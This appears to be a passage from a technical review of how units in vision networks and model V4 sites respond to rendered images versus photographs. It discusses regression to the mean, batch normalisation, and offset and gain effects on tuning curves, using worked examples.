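The most direct comparison of single units on matched images, *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026), used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, so it did not test renders either. Sen Sarma and colleagues trained the network InceptionV3 to recognise scenes from the SUN2012 photograph collection and recorded the 64 units of its last layer before the output. They then made two artificial counterparts of each test photograph with versions of Stable Diffusion. One version received only a text prompt with the type of scene and a list of the objects in it. The other also received the photograph and kept most of its layout.

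Sen Sarma and colleagues had labels for 25 of the units, such as "bathtub" or "snowy mountain", and had checked on images from the web that these units usually respond to what the label names. They compared each unit's activation on photographs and generated images, using only photographs in which annotators had marked an object that matched the unit's label. The photograph produced the higher activation in 65.7% of 890 comparisons with images generated from text alone, and in 74.0% of 885 comparisons with images generated from the photograph and text. Both figures should be about 50% if the type of image made no difference.

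Repeating the experiment with a different network (ResNet50V2) and photograph collection (ADE20K) gave 71.8% for images generated from text alone, but only 53.6% for those that also used the photograph. With a different generator, FLUX.1, the figures were 69.2% and 57.2%. The effect was in the same direction each time, but its size varied a lot.

These results are only indirect evidence about renders. A renderer calculates an image from a description of surfaces, lights and a camera, whereas an image generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, and the two make different mistakes. The generated images also match the content of the photographs only loosely. A prompt for a bathtub may produce a smaller one than the photograph shows, or none at all, and either could lower the activation of the bathtub unit. Starting from the photograph keeps the layout closer,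 but Sen Sarma and colleagues note that this method visibly distorted some images, especially low-resolution ones.

### Why choosing strong responses inflates the difference

Sen Sarma and colleagues also report that the photograph produced the higher activation in 95.9% of comparisons with images generated from text. They included only cases in which the photograph brought a unit to at least 80% of its maximum over all photographs, a selection that favours the photographs.

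Suppose a unit outputs a random whole number from 1 to 10 for any image, with every number equally likely for photographs and copies alike. Across all pairs, the photograph has the higher activation 45% of the time, the copy has it 45% of the time, and 10% are ties. If the researcher keeps only the pairs in which the photograph gave 8, 9 or 10, the photograph has the higher activation 80% of the time and the copy only 10%. The difference arises because the researcher has selected photographs with unusually high activations, while the activations for their copies are mostly closer to the average. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

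The study's own control experiments show how large the effect might be. Sen Sarma and colleagues compared the original photographs with compressed or blurred versions of themselves. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the original photograph produced the higher activation, for the SUN2012 photographs and InceptionV3:

| Version compared with the photograph | Cases chosen by the unit's label | Cases chosen by a strong response to the photograph |
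|---|---|---|
| Generated from text | 65.7% | 95.9% |
| Generated from photograph and text | 74.0% | 92.4% |
| JPEG compression | 47.8% | 67.7% |
| Mild blur | 50.8% | 75.4% |
| Medium blur | 57.1% | 76.2% |

JPEG compression and mild blur made almost no difference when the researchers chose cases by label, but appeared to weaken the units' responses in about seven out of ten cases when they chose by strong response. Sen Sarma and colleagues conclude that compression affects strong activations more than weak ones. That may be right, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern without any such sensitivity. It also explains why the two kinds of generated image swap ranks depending on how cases are chosen. Images made from text alone share less with the photograph, so the photograph's activation predicts the copy's activation less well, and selecting for strong responses inflates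 the difference more.

Another of the study's tests favours photographs even more strongly. It counts the units that pass the 80% threshold for a photograph, then counts how many *of those units* also pass it for the copy. The second count can never be larger than the first, so whenever the two differed, the photograph had the higher count. This happened for compressed and blurred photographs as well as for generated images.

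The 65.7% and 74.0% figures are better estimates because the label doesn't depend on how strongly the unit responded to that particular photograph. But the researchers dropped every comparison in which either image gave an activation of zero, so the figures exclude cases where a generated image silenced a unit completely.

Researchers who probe units with renders often start with the photographs that activate a unit most. If they then render those scenes and find weaker activations, some of the drop would have appeared with almost any second image of the same scenes, because the photographs were chosen for their high activations. They can avoid this by choosing scenes by label rather than by activation. They can also start with the renders that activate the unit most and check whether the matching photographs produce weaker activations.

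### How a shift can spread through batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks, including ResNets, contain a step that can carry a difference between renders and photographs from one layer to the next. *Batch normalisation* rescales each unit's value x to

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x, and γ and β are numbers the network learns. During training, the network calculates μ and σ from each small batch of images, so the following layers receive values with a stable mean and spread. After training, it normally uses fixed values of μ and σ that describe the training photographs.

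Suppose x has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for photographs, but a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 for renders. For simplicity, let γ be 1 and β be 0. Using the stored values of 10 and 2, batch normalisation gives photographs a mean of 0 and renders a mean of −1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Most networks then replace negative values with zero. If the values are normally distributed, the unit is active for half the photographs but only about one render in 700. The next layer learned its weights when this unit was active half the time, so with renders it receives far less input from the unit than it did in training.

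Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced AdaBN, an early method for dealing with this, in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*. It keeps the network's weights but recalculates μ and σ for every unit on the new kind of image. In the example, using the renders' own values (μ = 7, σ = 1) would bring their mean back to 0, and the unit would be active for half of them.

Li and colleagues first checked whether the means and variances of unit activations differ between image collections. They ran images of the same object classes from Caltech-256 and Bing image search through an ImageNet-trained Inception network in batches of 64. A simple classifier identified which collection a batch came from almost perfectly, using only these statistics from one layer. Maps of the statistics showed separate clusters in both shallow and deep layers.

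They also measured how much each unit's distribution differed between two collections, using symmetric KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Recalculating the statistics removed most of the difference between images from Amazon and images from a webcam. The average divergence fell from 0.061 to 0.013 in a deep layer and from 0.072 to 0.023 in a shallow one. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, a 2022 review, describes several later methods that build on this idea by treating the mean and variance as specific to one kind of image.

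Unfamiliar images can also raise activations. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared ImageNet photographs with iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals in categories that ImageNet does not contain. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, units had nearly the same average activation on ImageNet photographs. On iNaturalist photographs, the averages varied widely, and some were very high. When Sun and colleagues recalculated the batch-normalisation statistics on the iNaturalist photographs, the pattern resembled the one for ImageNet photographs.

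Batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues found similarly irregular activations in networks that used two other kinds of normalisation. AlexNet doesn't use batch normalisation, so its weak activations for shapes in the later layers must have another cause. Neither Li and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested renders in these experiments, but their results show that changing the kind of image can shift activations throughout a network. Switching to renders could plausibly do the same.

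A researcher could recalculate the network's normalization statistics on renders to see whether a unit's unusual activations disappear. If they do, most of the difference was a change in mean and spread. But the recalculation changes the network, so any tuning curve measured afterwards describes the modified network. It can also hide real differences in content, such as a larger share of side views among the renders.

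### Newer networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and the study with the most detail on single units used a network from 2012. Many newer vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, use the transformer architecture. Transformers usually calculate normalisation statistics separately for each image, so they have no stored averages from training photographs to cause a mismatch. They may still respond differently to artificial images, because group normalisation, which Sun and colleagues also tested, uses each image's own statistics too.

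A narrow search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that directly compares how single units in transformers, CLIP or DINO respond to renders and photographs, though such studies may exist elsewhere. The nearest work concerns whole layers. For example, *Habitat-GS* reported distances between renders and photographs in CLIP and DINOv2, but these distances don't show which units differ or whether their tuning changes.

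*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) trains a detector for synthetic images on 1,024 features from CLIP's last layer. CLIP converts these into 768 features for matching images with text, but the detector doesn't use those because the conversion may discard visual information that separates synthetic images from real ones. If so, someone probing CLIP with renders could find a different domain gap before the conversion than after it.

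## When a shift in responses changes the conclusion about a unit

A unit that responds more weakly to renders than to photographs may still respond most to the same view in both. If its activation drops by the same amount at every view, a researcher using renders will usually identify the preferred view correctly but may overestimate the unit's selectivity. If the renders lack something the unit relies on at certain views, the researcher may also get the preferred view wrong.

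### Offset, gain and interaction

Most units in convolutional networks compute their output in two steps. They add up weighted activations from the previous layer together with a constant, the *bias*, and then replace the total with zero if it is negative. The total is the unit's input, and zero is its *threshold*. A researcher can write the input for a render of a car at angle θ as

input(θ) = gain × tuning(θ) + offset + interaction(θ),

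where tuning(θ) is the input for a photograph of the same car at the same angle. The activation is max(0, input), meaning the input or zero, whichever is larger.

If the unit responded to renders exactly as it does to photographs, the gain would be 1 and the other two terms would be 0. The offset raises or lowers the input by the same amount at every angle. The gain, a positive number, multiplies the whole curve. The interaction is the remaining difference, which varies with the angle. *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways* uses nearly the same formula for biological neurons, without the interaction.

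In the earlier batch-normalisation example, renders had a mean 1.5 lower than photographs and half the spread. If both sets showed the same scenes, that would correspond to a gain of 0.5 and an offset of −1.5.

### How an offset narrows a tuning curve

A unit that responds most strongly to cars seen from the front might have an activation of max(0, 2 + 3cos θ) for photographs. The table compares this with its activation for two kinds of render. One adds an offset of −2.5, which gives max(0, −0.5 + 3cos θ), and the other halves the gain, which gives max(0, 1 + 1.5cos θ).

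| Angle from the front | Photographs | Renders, offset −2.5 | Renders, gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 45° | 4.12 | 1.62 | 2.06 |
| 90° | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Angle at which activation is half its peak | 80° | 54° | 80° |

With the offset, the unit still prefers the front, but it looks more narrowly tuned than it is. Subtracting 2.5 lowers the activation from 5 to 2.5 at the front and from 2 to 0 at the side, so the difference between them shrinks from 3 to 2.5. Subtracting one view's activation from another's therefore cancels an offset only if neither activation has reached zero.

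A positive offset has the opposite effect. With an offset of +4, the unit outputs 9 at the front and 3 at the rear, and its activation doesn't fall to half the peak until 120°.

Harris, Dunn and Meister (2023), in *Asymmetric retinal direction tuning predicts optokinetic eye movements across stimulus conditions*, tested the effect of an offset on cells in the mouse retina that respond to movement in a particular direction. While a bar drifted across the retina in eight directions, they injected a constant current that raised or lowered a cell's voltage by about 6 millivolts, whatever the bar's direction. Cells fired for a wider range of directions when the current raised their voltage than when it lowered it, but the direction selectivity of the voltage below the firing threshold stayed the same. Reducing the bar's contrast fivefold also narrowed the tuning of the firing but not the direction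 selectivity of the voltage. The contrast result is the closer parallel to rendered images because the experimenters changed only the image.

Variety among the rendered cars can also change the width of an average curve. In the offset example, suppose half of the cars add 2 to the input and the other half subtract 2. The average input stays the same, but at 90° the first half now gives an activation of 1.5 and the second half gives 0, so the average activation rises from 0 to 0.75. The average curve falls to half its peak at about 71° instead of 54°. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* reports a similar effect in the visual cortex of food-restricted mice. The neurons' voltages became more variable and their firing was 32% more broadly tuned to orientation, although the tuning of the voltage had not changed. So renders with little variety could make a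 unit look more selective than varied photographs would.

### Gain and fixed firing thresholds

Halving the gain halves every activation, so the tuning curve keeps its shape, with the same preferred view and half-peak angle. The conclusion can still change if the researcher counts a unit as firing only above a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, which is 80% of the unit's maximum of 5 on photographs. The unit then fires for photographs within 48° of the front, but never for renders, where it peaks at 2.5.

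Sen Sarma and colleagues used this 80% criterion in their one-sided test of AI-generated images. An average of 0.803 units per photograph passed it, but an average of only 0.057 also passed for the image generated from text, and 0.158 for the image generated from the photograph and text. Apart from regression to the mean, the drop could reflect lower gain, a negative offset or a real loss of tuning. In a fairer comparison, they counted the labelled units that fired for each image separately, so that either image could have more. Among pairs with unequal counts, the photograph had more in 64.6% when the other image was generated from text, and in 70.9% when it was generated from the photograph and text.

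Conclusions about invariance can depend on a firing threshold too. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2009. It sets a unit's threshold so that the unit fires for 1% of images, then divides how often the unit fires for transformed images by how often it fires overall. Quiroga and colleagues object that nobody has justified the 1% figure, and that firing rates have limited value for modern networks.

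If a researcher sets such a threshold on photographs and then tests renders, a unit with lower gain could score zero. Resetting the threshold on the renders corrects for the gain but not for an offset. With the threshold at 80% of each unit's maximum on renders, the unit with half the gain again fires within 48° of the front, but the unit with the offset fires only within 34°.

Fixed cut-offs also affect which units researchers study. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, drew tuning curves for a rendered scooter, a human head and a wire-like object in AlexNet and VGG-16. The plots include only units with a peak response above 2. A unit that peaked at 3 on photographs and 1.5 on renders would be missing from the plots.

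A pure change of gain is probably uncommon, because the bias does not shrink along with the other inputs. For instance, the weighted activations from the previous layer might come to 6 + 3cos θ and the bias to −4, giving the original 2 + 3cos θ. If renders halve the previous layer's activations, the input becomes 3 + 1.5cos θ − 4, or −1 + 1.5cos θ, which is a gain of 0.5 and an offset of −2. The unit now peaks at 0.5 and falls to half of that at 34°. Additive and multiplicative changes can also occur together in the brain. *Untangling stability and gain modulation in cortical circuits with multiple interneuron classes* describes two studies of auditory cortex in which switching either of two types of cell on or off caused both kinds of change.

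### When the preferred view changes

An offset or a change of gain cannot change which view gives a unit the larger input, but an interaction can. Suppose a unit responds to both a car's outline and the reflection of the road along its doors. The outline contributes 3 from the front and 2 from the side, and the reflection adds 4 from the side only. On photographs the unit outputs 3 for the front and 6 for the side, so it prefers the side. On renders with matte paint, which lack the reflection, it outputs 3 for the front and 2 for the side, so the researcher concludes that it prefers the front. The interaction is 0 for the front and −4 for the side.

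This example is hypothetical, but there is some evidence that surface cues matter. In *Beyond Pixels*, Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025) adjusted the shapes of three-dimensional objects to make their renders activate V4 neurons in a ResNet-50-based model as strongly as possible. The renders produced weaker responses than images optimised pixel by pixel, which they attribute to the renders' lack of texture. They also moved the light around an object made for one modelled neuron. The neuron responded strongly only to certain shadings, although the object's curved shape was visible under almost every light direction. They varied pose and lighting separately, so the experiment does not show whether the preferred pose depends on the light.

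It is unclear how common large interactions are. *A separable neural code in monkey IT enables perfect CAPTCHA decoding* tested neurons in inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the monkey visual system, with letters in different positions and distortions. Models that added or multiplied the effects of these properties captured most of the explainable variation in the neurons' responses. The units Tripp tested in AlexNet and VGG-16 were less regular. Many had similar preferences among shapes across sizes, but few preferred the same size for every shape. Neither study compared renders with photographs.

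An offset in one layer can also become an interaction in the next. Suppose a unit adds the output of unit A to four times the output of unit B. On photographs, A outputs 6 for the front and 0 for the side, while B outputs 0 for the front and 2 for the side. The totals are 6 for the front and 8 for the side. Now suppose that renders lower the inputs of A and B by 1 at both views. Outputs that were already zero cannot fall further, so the totals become 5 for the front and 4 for the side, and the preferred view changes from the side to the front. Li and colleagues similarly note that when batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit separately, the effect on the network's output is highly non-linear even with a single layer of weights, and that a deeper network can represent still more complicated changes.

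### What normalising removes

Researchers often normalise tuning curves before comparing them. Dividing each curve by its peak removes a difference in gain. Subtracting the minimum and then dividing by the range also removes an offset, but only if the threshold has not cut off part of either curve. In the worked example, both curves have a minimum of zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. Dividing by the peak then gives an activation at 90° of 0.4 for photographs and 0 for renders. A researcher might mistake this difference for an interaction.

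*Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* found this kind of discrepancy between the input and output of fruit fly neurons that respond both to the direction a fly faces and to how fast it turns. The strength of tuning to one property depended significantly on the other in the neurons' firing rates (p = 0.009) but not in their voltages (p = 0.454). With only six recordings, the test may have missed a weak interaction in the voltages.

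Neuroscientists also estimate gain and offset by plotting responses in one condition against responses in another and fitting a straight line. *Activation of M1 cholinergic receptors in mouse somatosensory cortex enhances information processing* explains that the slope gives the multiplicative change and the intercept the additive change. A threshold distorts this estimate too. The unit with the offset has a gain of 1 and an offset of −2.5, but a line fitted to eight evenly spaced views has a slope of 0.45 and an intercept of −0.26, which wrongly suggests that the gain fell by about half. Fitting only the views at which both activations are above zero gives the correct values.

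*Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* excludes cells from its gain analysis if their tuning curves in the two conditions are not significantly correlated, because their gain cannot be estimated. A study comparing renders with photographs should still report such units, since they may have the largest interactions.

With an artificial network, researchers can avoid part of the problem by recording each unit's input before the threshold. Pospisil and colleagues did this in AlexNet, recording the activations as well. In the worked example, the inputs run from −1 to 5 for photographs and from −3.5 to 2.5 for renders, so subtracting each curve's minimum and dividing by its range makes the two curves identical. Recording the inputs does not undo the effects of thresholds in earlier layers. Many transformers replace the hard threshold with a smooth function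 that squeezes most negative values towards zero, which can distort tuning curves similarly but more gradually.

### Silent units and the single best render

With an offset of −6, the input to the unit in the worked example is −1 for the front view and −7 for the rear view. Its activation is therefore zero for every render, although its input varies as much with viewpoint as before. Someone looking only at the activations might conclude that the unit is unrelated to cars, or even that it is perfectly invariant to viewpoint.

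When Tripp covered parts of simple shapes with black squares, units in AlexNet and VGG-16 tended to keep their order of preference among the shapes, but their responses weakened as he covered more of each shape. VGG-16 units gave the same minimal response to every shape once half of it was covered. A lack of response may also mean that the researcher has not yet found an image the unit responds to. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) notes that neurons that appeared uninterpretable can show clear selectivity when researchers test them with more varied images.

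Picking the one render that activates a unit most is risky because an accidental detail may have caused the high activation. Suppose a unit outputs 3 for side views of a car and 2 for front views, but one render in 100 has a jagged edge or stray highlight that adds 3. If the researcher makes 100 renders of each view, there is an 87% chance that the render with the highest activation contains such a detail, and a 23% chance that it shows the front of the car. Averaging over the renders of each view is much safer, since the expected averages are 3.03 for the side and 2.03 for the front.

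A negative offset makes accidents more important. If it lowers every input in this example by 3, ordinary renders give zero and only renders with an accident activate the unit. *Intracellular responses to frequency modulated tones in the dorsal cortex* raises a similar concern about neurons in the mouse auditory system. Some neurons that appeared highly selective had fired only a few times, and their underlying voltages often showed little selectivity. The study suggests that their apparent preference for a particular rate of change in pitch may have been accidental.

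### Which conclusions are at risk

A shift in responses can change which of two units responds more strongly, even when each unit keeps its preferred view. If one unit peaks at 5 on photographs and another at 4, and their responses to renders are lower by 2.5 and 0.5, their peaks on renders are 2.5 and 3.5, which reverses their order. Shifts varied between units in the study by Sen Sarma and colleagues. For images generated from the photograph and text, 53 of the 64 units had a lower average activation than for the photographs, by 0.003 to 0.595, and the other 11 showed no drop.

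The table shows how each kind of shift affects conclusions based on activations after the threshold. The offset and gain columns apply when there is no interaction.

| Conclusion | Offset | Change of gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred value | Safe unless the unit falls silent | Safe | Can change |
| Tuning width at half the peak | Too narrow if the offset is negative, too wide if it is positive | Safe | Can change in either direction |
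| Invariance | A silenced unit looks invariant; a positive offset makes variation look small relative to the peak | Low gain makes a tuned unit look flat unless the researcher normalises the curve | A missing cue can hide variation or create it |
| Absence of response | A negative offset can silence a responsive unit | Cannot silence a unit, but can keep it below a fixed firing threshold | A missing cue can silence a responsive unit |
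| Ranking of units by peak activation | Can change if offsets differ between units | Can change if gains differ between units | Can change |

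## Controls inside the rendered set: studies of three-dimensional shape

Researchers often compare one set of renders with another rather than with photographs. To test whether a unit responds to solid, three-dimensional shape, they can render a rounded object with shading, then render the same outline filled with one flat colour. Both images come from the same renderer, so a unit that responds weakly to renders in general should not respond more strongly to either one. This reasoning works only if the two kinds of render are about equally unlike photographs.

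### What the comparison cancels

Suppose a unit outputs 6 for photographs of both a rounded stone and a grey paper cut-out with the same outline. The unit does not respond more strongly to solid shapes than to flat ones. The table shows two results a researcher might get from renders of the same two objects.

| Images | Solid | Flat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Renders, both 2 lower | 4 | 4 | 0 |
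| Renders, solid 2 lower and flat 5 lower | 4 | 1 | 3 |

An offset that affects both renders equally cancels in the subtraction, provided neither activation has reached zero. In the last row, the flat render has lost more activation than the solid one. A photographed cut-out has paper grain, slightly uneven light and sensor noise, whereas every pixel inside the flat render has the same value. The researcher would conclude that the unit strongly prefers solid shape, and testing more renders of the same two kinds would lead to the same conclusion.

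The size of this effect is hard to guess. AlexNet was not trained on simple flat shapes, as Pospisil and colleagues point out, yet on average such shapes did not narrow the range of activations in its convolutional layers. Individual units may differ widely from that average.

### Solid and flat shapes in V4 and AlexNet

The best-known study with this design is by Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021), in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*. It asked whether neurons in macaque V4 respond to solid shape or only to flat patterns. The possible shapes were far too numerous to try them all on a living neuron, so the researchers searched for the ones each neuron preferred:

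1. They showed the monkey 80 random solid shapes, in two separate groups of 40. Each shape had two to four smoothly joined limbs.
2. They made altered copies of shapes, mostly those that had produced strong responses, for example by bending or lengthening a limb, and added some new random shapes.
3. They rendered the five best shapes from each group in four versions: solid and matte, solid and polished, flat and bright, and flat and dark. To make the flat versions, they turned off the renderer's lighting.
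4. They showed all of these to the monkey and repeated the process from the second step.

They then calculated a *solid–flat index* for each neuron:

index = (S − F)/max(S, F).

S is the sum of the neuron's responses to the solid versions, using whichever of matte and polished gave the higher average. F is the same sum for the flat versions, using bright or dark. The index is 1 for a neuron that responds only to solid shapes, 0 for one that responds equally to both, and −1 for one that responds only to flat shapes. One neuron in the paper scored 0.568, so its responses to flat versions were 43% as strong as those to solid ones.

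Of 143 neurons, 94 (66%) scored above zero. The paper's abstract describes roughly half of V4 neurons as favouring solid shape.

Srinath and colleagues ran nearly the same search on AlexNet's third convolutional layer. They tested each unit with 800 solid shapes, shown in the colour that activated it most, and with 380 sets of the four versions. The 376 units that responded often enough had a mean index of 0.15, and their scores were distributed much like those of the V4 neurons. They call this match with one network preliminary. Neither of the two later studies described below repeats the test on a newer classifier.

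Because the index is a ratio, it changes when both activations shift by the same amount, whereas a plain difference would not. A unit that outputs 6 for solid shapes and 4 for flat ones scores 0.33. If both activations fall by 2, it scores 0.5, and if both fall by 3.5, it scores 0.8. The sign is the same in all three cases, so the share of units above zero is more trustworthy than their average score.

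### A search that starts from solid shapes

The search chose shapes that produced strong responses as solids, which gives the solid versions an advantage. Suppose a unit's activations have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for both solid and flat shapes, and its activations to the two versions of a shape have a correlation of 0.8. The search might pick a shape that gives 9 as a solid, two standard deviations above the mean. The flat version will give 8.2 on average, so the index is 0.09 even though the unit has no overall preference. The same regression to the mean inflated some of Sen Sarma and colleagues' figures.

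Srinath and colleagues say they could not find a way to run the search from flat shapes. They argue that this did little harm, because most neurons' responses to the solid and flat versions were highly correlated, so searching with either kind should lead to the same shapes. As further evidence, they used a microscope to record many V4 neurons at once while showing a fixed set of L- and C-shaped figures, which no search had selected. Solid-preferring neurons were also common in this experiment, and the mean index in one region was 0.18.

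The fixed set removes the objection for V4 but not for AlexNet, where every value comes from shapes that a search had selected. A mean of 0.15 is small enough that selection could account for much of it.

### Checks on V4 that AlexNet did not get

Srinath and colleagues ran three further tests on V4 neurons to rule out simpler explanations:

- **Contrast.** They showed 11 solid-preferring neurons solid and flat shapes at a range of brightness levels. The mean index was 0.26, compared with 0.46 in the original search.
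- **Random dots.** They built solid and flat shapes entirely from dots, giving each eye a slightly different picture so that only the apparent depth of the dots distinguished the two. Eleven solid-preferring neurons had a mean index of 0.21, compared with 0.37 originally.
- **Chrome and glass.** They rendered shapes in mirror-like and transparent materials. For 20 of 25 neurons, the shapes that had produced strong responses in the search still produced stronger responses than those that had produced weak ones.

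Regression to the mean probably also explains part of the decline in the first two tests, because the researchers had picked neurons with high scores.

The test with dots comes closest to solving the problem in the table. Its solid and flat versions have the same dots at the same density, so neither is an empty patch of colour. But the test needs a separate image for each eye, and AlexNet takes in one image at a time. The chrome and glass test compares solid shapes only with each other. It shows that a neuron's preference among shapes persists when the material changes, but it doesn't test whether the neuron prefers solid shapes to flat ones.

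The paper describes no test with photographs on either the monkeys or AlexNet. The most realistic images show chrome and glass objects, some in a rendered room or a field of grass with surface textures from online libraries. The evidence for solid shape tuning in AlexNet therefore comes entirely from comparing plain renders with each other, although the network was trained on photographs.

### The same comparison in a model of V4

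Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes Using Deep Learning*, used a computer model of V4, called a *digital twin*, to test far more images than a monkey could be shown. The model is a convolutional network that an earlier project had fitted to recordings from three macaques. The monkeys had looked at tens of thousands of ImageNet photographs while a camera recorded activity across the surface of V4. For any image, the network predicts the response at each of 3,048 small sites, each containing about 100 neurons.

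Bian and colleagues generated solid shapes by the same procedure as Srinath and colleagues and made a library of about 30,000 images with the rendering program Blender. Their index has the same form, but it uses the single best response on each side instead of the sum:

index = (best solid − best flat)/max(best solid, best flat).

They varied the lighting because a site might respond to a bright patch in one place rather than to solid shape. The lamp stood 45° above the object and moved around it in steps of 60°. They left out one position behind the object, which gave five lighting directions. The object, camera, material and background stayed the same.

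They also added new flat controls to address the concern in the table, that a site might respond weakly to a uniform shape because it has no surface features. They filled the outlines with random noise or random blobs and kept the average brightness the same as in the uniform versions. If a site still responds more to the solid shape than to these controls, a lack of surface features is a less likely explanation.

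### What the added controls changed

The paper describes the effect of the noise and blobs mainly in words and does not report how many sites changed preference. The map of solid- and flat-preferring sites kept its layout. Similar sites still clustered, and the boundaries between clusters were cleaner.

The formula uses the best response on the flat side, so an extra flat control can raise that value or leave it unchanged. The index for a given site and lighting direction can therefore only fall or stay the same, which makes a positive index more convincing than before. A negative index becomes less convincing, because each outline now has one solid version but six flat ones (four brightness levels, noise and blobs).

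For example, suppose a site's responses follow the same exponential distribution for solid and flat images. On average, the best of 1,000 solid images would produce about 7.5 times the mean response, and the best of 6,000 flat images about 9.3 times, so the index would be about −0.19 even though the site has no preference. The real effect must be smaller, because six versions of one outline produce similar responses. This effect may still help explain why the scores in this study had a long tail on the flat side even before the noise and blobs, when each outline already had several flat versions. Srinath and colleagues used two versions on each side and found no such tail.

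The controls also seem to have affected the paper's main finding, that sites preferring textures to simple outlines tend to prefer flat surfaces to solid ones. With uniform flat shapes and one lighting direction, the correlation between texture preference and the solid–flat index was −0.35. Using more lighting directions changed it only to −0.39. The correlation averaged −0.59 when the index was calculated separately for each lighting direction and included the noise and blobs. Noise is itself a kind of texture, so a texture-preferring site will respond to a noisy flat shape and score as flat-preferring partly for that reason.

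In another comparison, which avoids this problem, Bian and colleagues wrapped photographic textures around the solid shapes and filled the flat outlines with the same textures. The average correlation was −0.65, so the link between texture and flatness doesn't depend on texturing only the flat outlines.

However, 787 of the 3,048 sites (26%) changed from solid-preferring to flat-preferring, or the reverse, when the researchers added texture. Sites that score within 0.1 of zero are prone to this, so some of the changes may be minor. Bian and colleagues suggest instead that V4 relies on different groups of neurons depending on whether shading or texture is more informative. Either way, the preference measured with plain surfaces did not hold for textured renders at about a quarter of the sites, and photographs usually contain textured surfaces.

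### Weak responses and large scores

Bian and colleagues describe one site that appeared to prefer flat shapes strongly, with an average index of −0.78 over the lighting directions. Its responses ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 for these renders and from 0.30 to 0.42 for the photographs it preferred. If the best flat shape gives 0.10, an index of −0.78 means the best solid shape gives about 0.02. The difference of 0.08 is smaller than the spread of 0.12 among the preferred photographs.

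Those photographs were chosen for strong responses, so some of the gap would appear with any second set of images. But the site also responded strongly (0.37 to 0.43) to its preferred images from a set of flat shapes and textures, and most of those images had prominent textures. Bian and colleagues accept that plain shapes alone might not establish that this site genuinely prefers flat shapes. Adding texture to the renders brought the index to −0.39 without raising the responses above 0.10.

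A second site preferred solid shapes, and its responses to renders (0.05 to 0.14) came closer to its responses to preferred photographs (0.18 to 0.20). Its index was only 0.08 for plain shapes and 0.38 for textured ones. Ranking sites by the size of their index on plain shapes would put the first site far ahead, even though the renders barely activated it.

### When the model meets unfamiliar images

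The digital twin learned to predict V4's responses to photographs. When Bian and colleagues show it a grey shape with branching limbs, they are asking for predictions about images unlike any it was fitted on. This adds a second source of error to the one that affects experiments on real neurons. The total error is

(model on renders − neurons on renders) + (neurons on renders − neurons on photographs).

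The first bracket is the model's error in predicting how real neurons respond to renders. The second is the domain gap present in any study that uses renders. Either can be large even when the model fits photographs well. For instance, a group of neurons might respond to roundness while the model predicts their responses from fur, because fur and rounded bodies occur together in photographs. The model's predictions for photographs would be good, but it would predict little response to a smooth, rounded render.

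Recordings from monkeys looking at the same renders would measure the first bracket. Earlier experiments by Srinath and colleagues provide a rough check, with mixed results. Srinath and colleagues also found solid- and flat-preferring neurons in separate clusters, but the neurons' scores were centred slightly on the solid side, whereas the model's lean towards flat. The mismatch could come from the model, from the uneven number of flat controls, or from averaging about 100 neurons at each site.

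Bian and colleagues also compared 500 photographs of objects with scrambled versions that kept the local texture but destroyed the object. If solid-preferring sites respond to solid shape in photographs, they might be expected to favour the intact objects. The correlation between this preference and the solid–flat index was −0.05 for plain shapes under one light, and averaged 0.14 over the separate lighting directions and 0.29 over the textured renders. The connection is therefore weak at best. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because scrambling removes outlines and the arrangement of parts along with the shading. The scrambled images are also artificial, so the two sets again differ in how closely they resemble photographs.

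### Different scenes with the same activations

Some researchers use the network's own activations to choose which renders to compare. *MRD* (Beilharz and Wallis, 2025) starts with a render of a target scene, such as a dragon, and records a network's activations for it. It then adjusts a second scene, which starts with a different object, usually a sphere, until the network's activations for the two scenes match. Two physically different scenes that produce the same activations are *model metamers*, a term from research on human vision, where different mixtures of light can look like the same colour.

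The adjustments depend on a *differentiable renderer*, which calculates how each pixel would change if a scene parameter changed slightly. Combining this with a calculation of how the network's activations would change with each pixel shows which way to move every point on the object's surface to bring the activations closer to the target's. The shape experiments adjust only the surface, not the material or the light. The sphere starts with 16,000 points, and the program compares most objects from 25 viewpoints. Other experiments keep the shape fixed and adjust the material.

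Beilharz and Wallis tested six networks, including designs newer than AlexNet, such as CLIP and DINOv2. They examined whole layers, or scores that combine several layers, rather than single units. For networks that provide a list of activations, they measured similarity by the angle between two lists, which ignores overall gain, so activations of 6 and 2 count as identical to activations of 3 and 1.

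The researchers set the threshold for a match by adjusting the second scene to reproduce the target's pixels and measuring how similar the activations became. A later run that used only the activations counted as a match if it reached at least that similarity, which happened in 15 of 71 shape experiments. For materials, the paper lists 20 matches and four failures, although its text gives 21 matches.

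These counts depend heavily on the reference level, so activations can be further apart in a "match" than in a "failure". CLIP's similarity for a translucent material was 0.706, which counted as a match because the pixel-based run reached only 0.653. ResNet-50's similarity for a matte material was 0.965, which counted as a failure because its reference level was 0.968.

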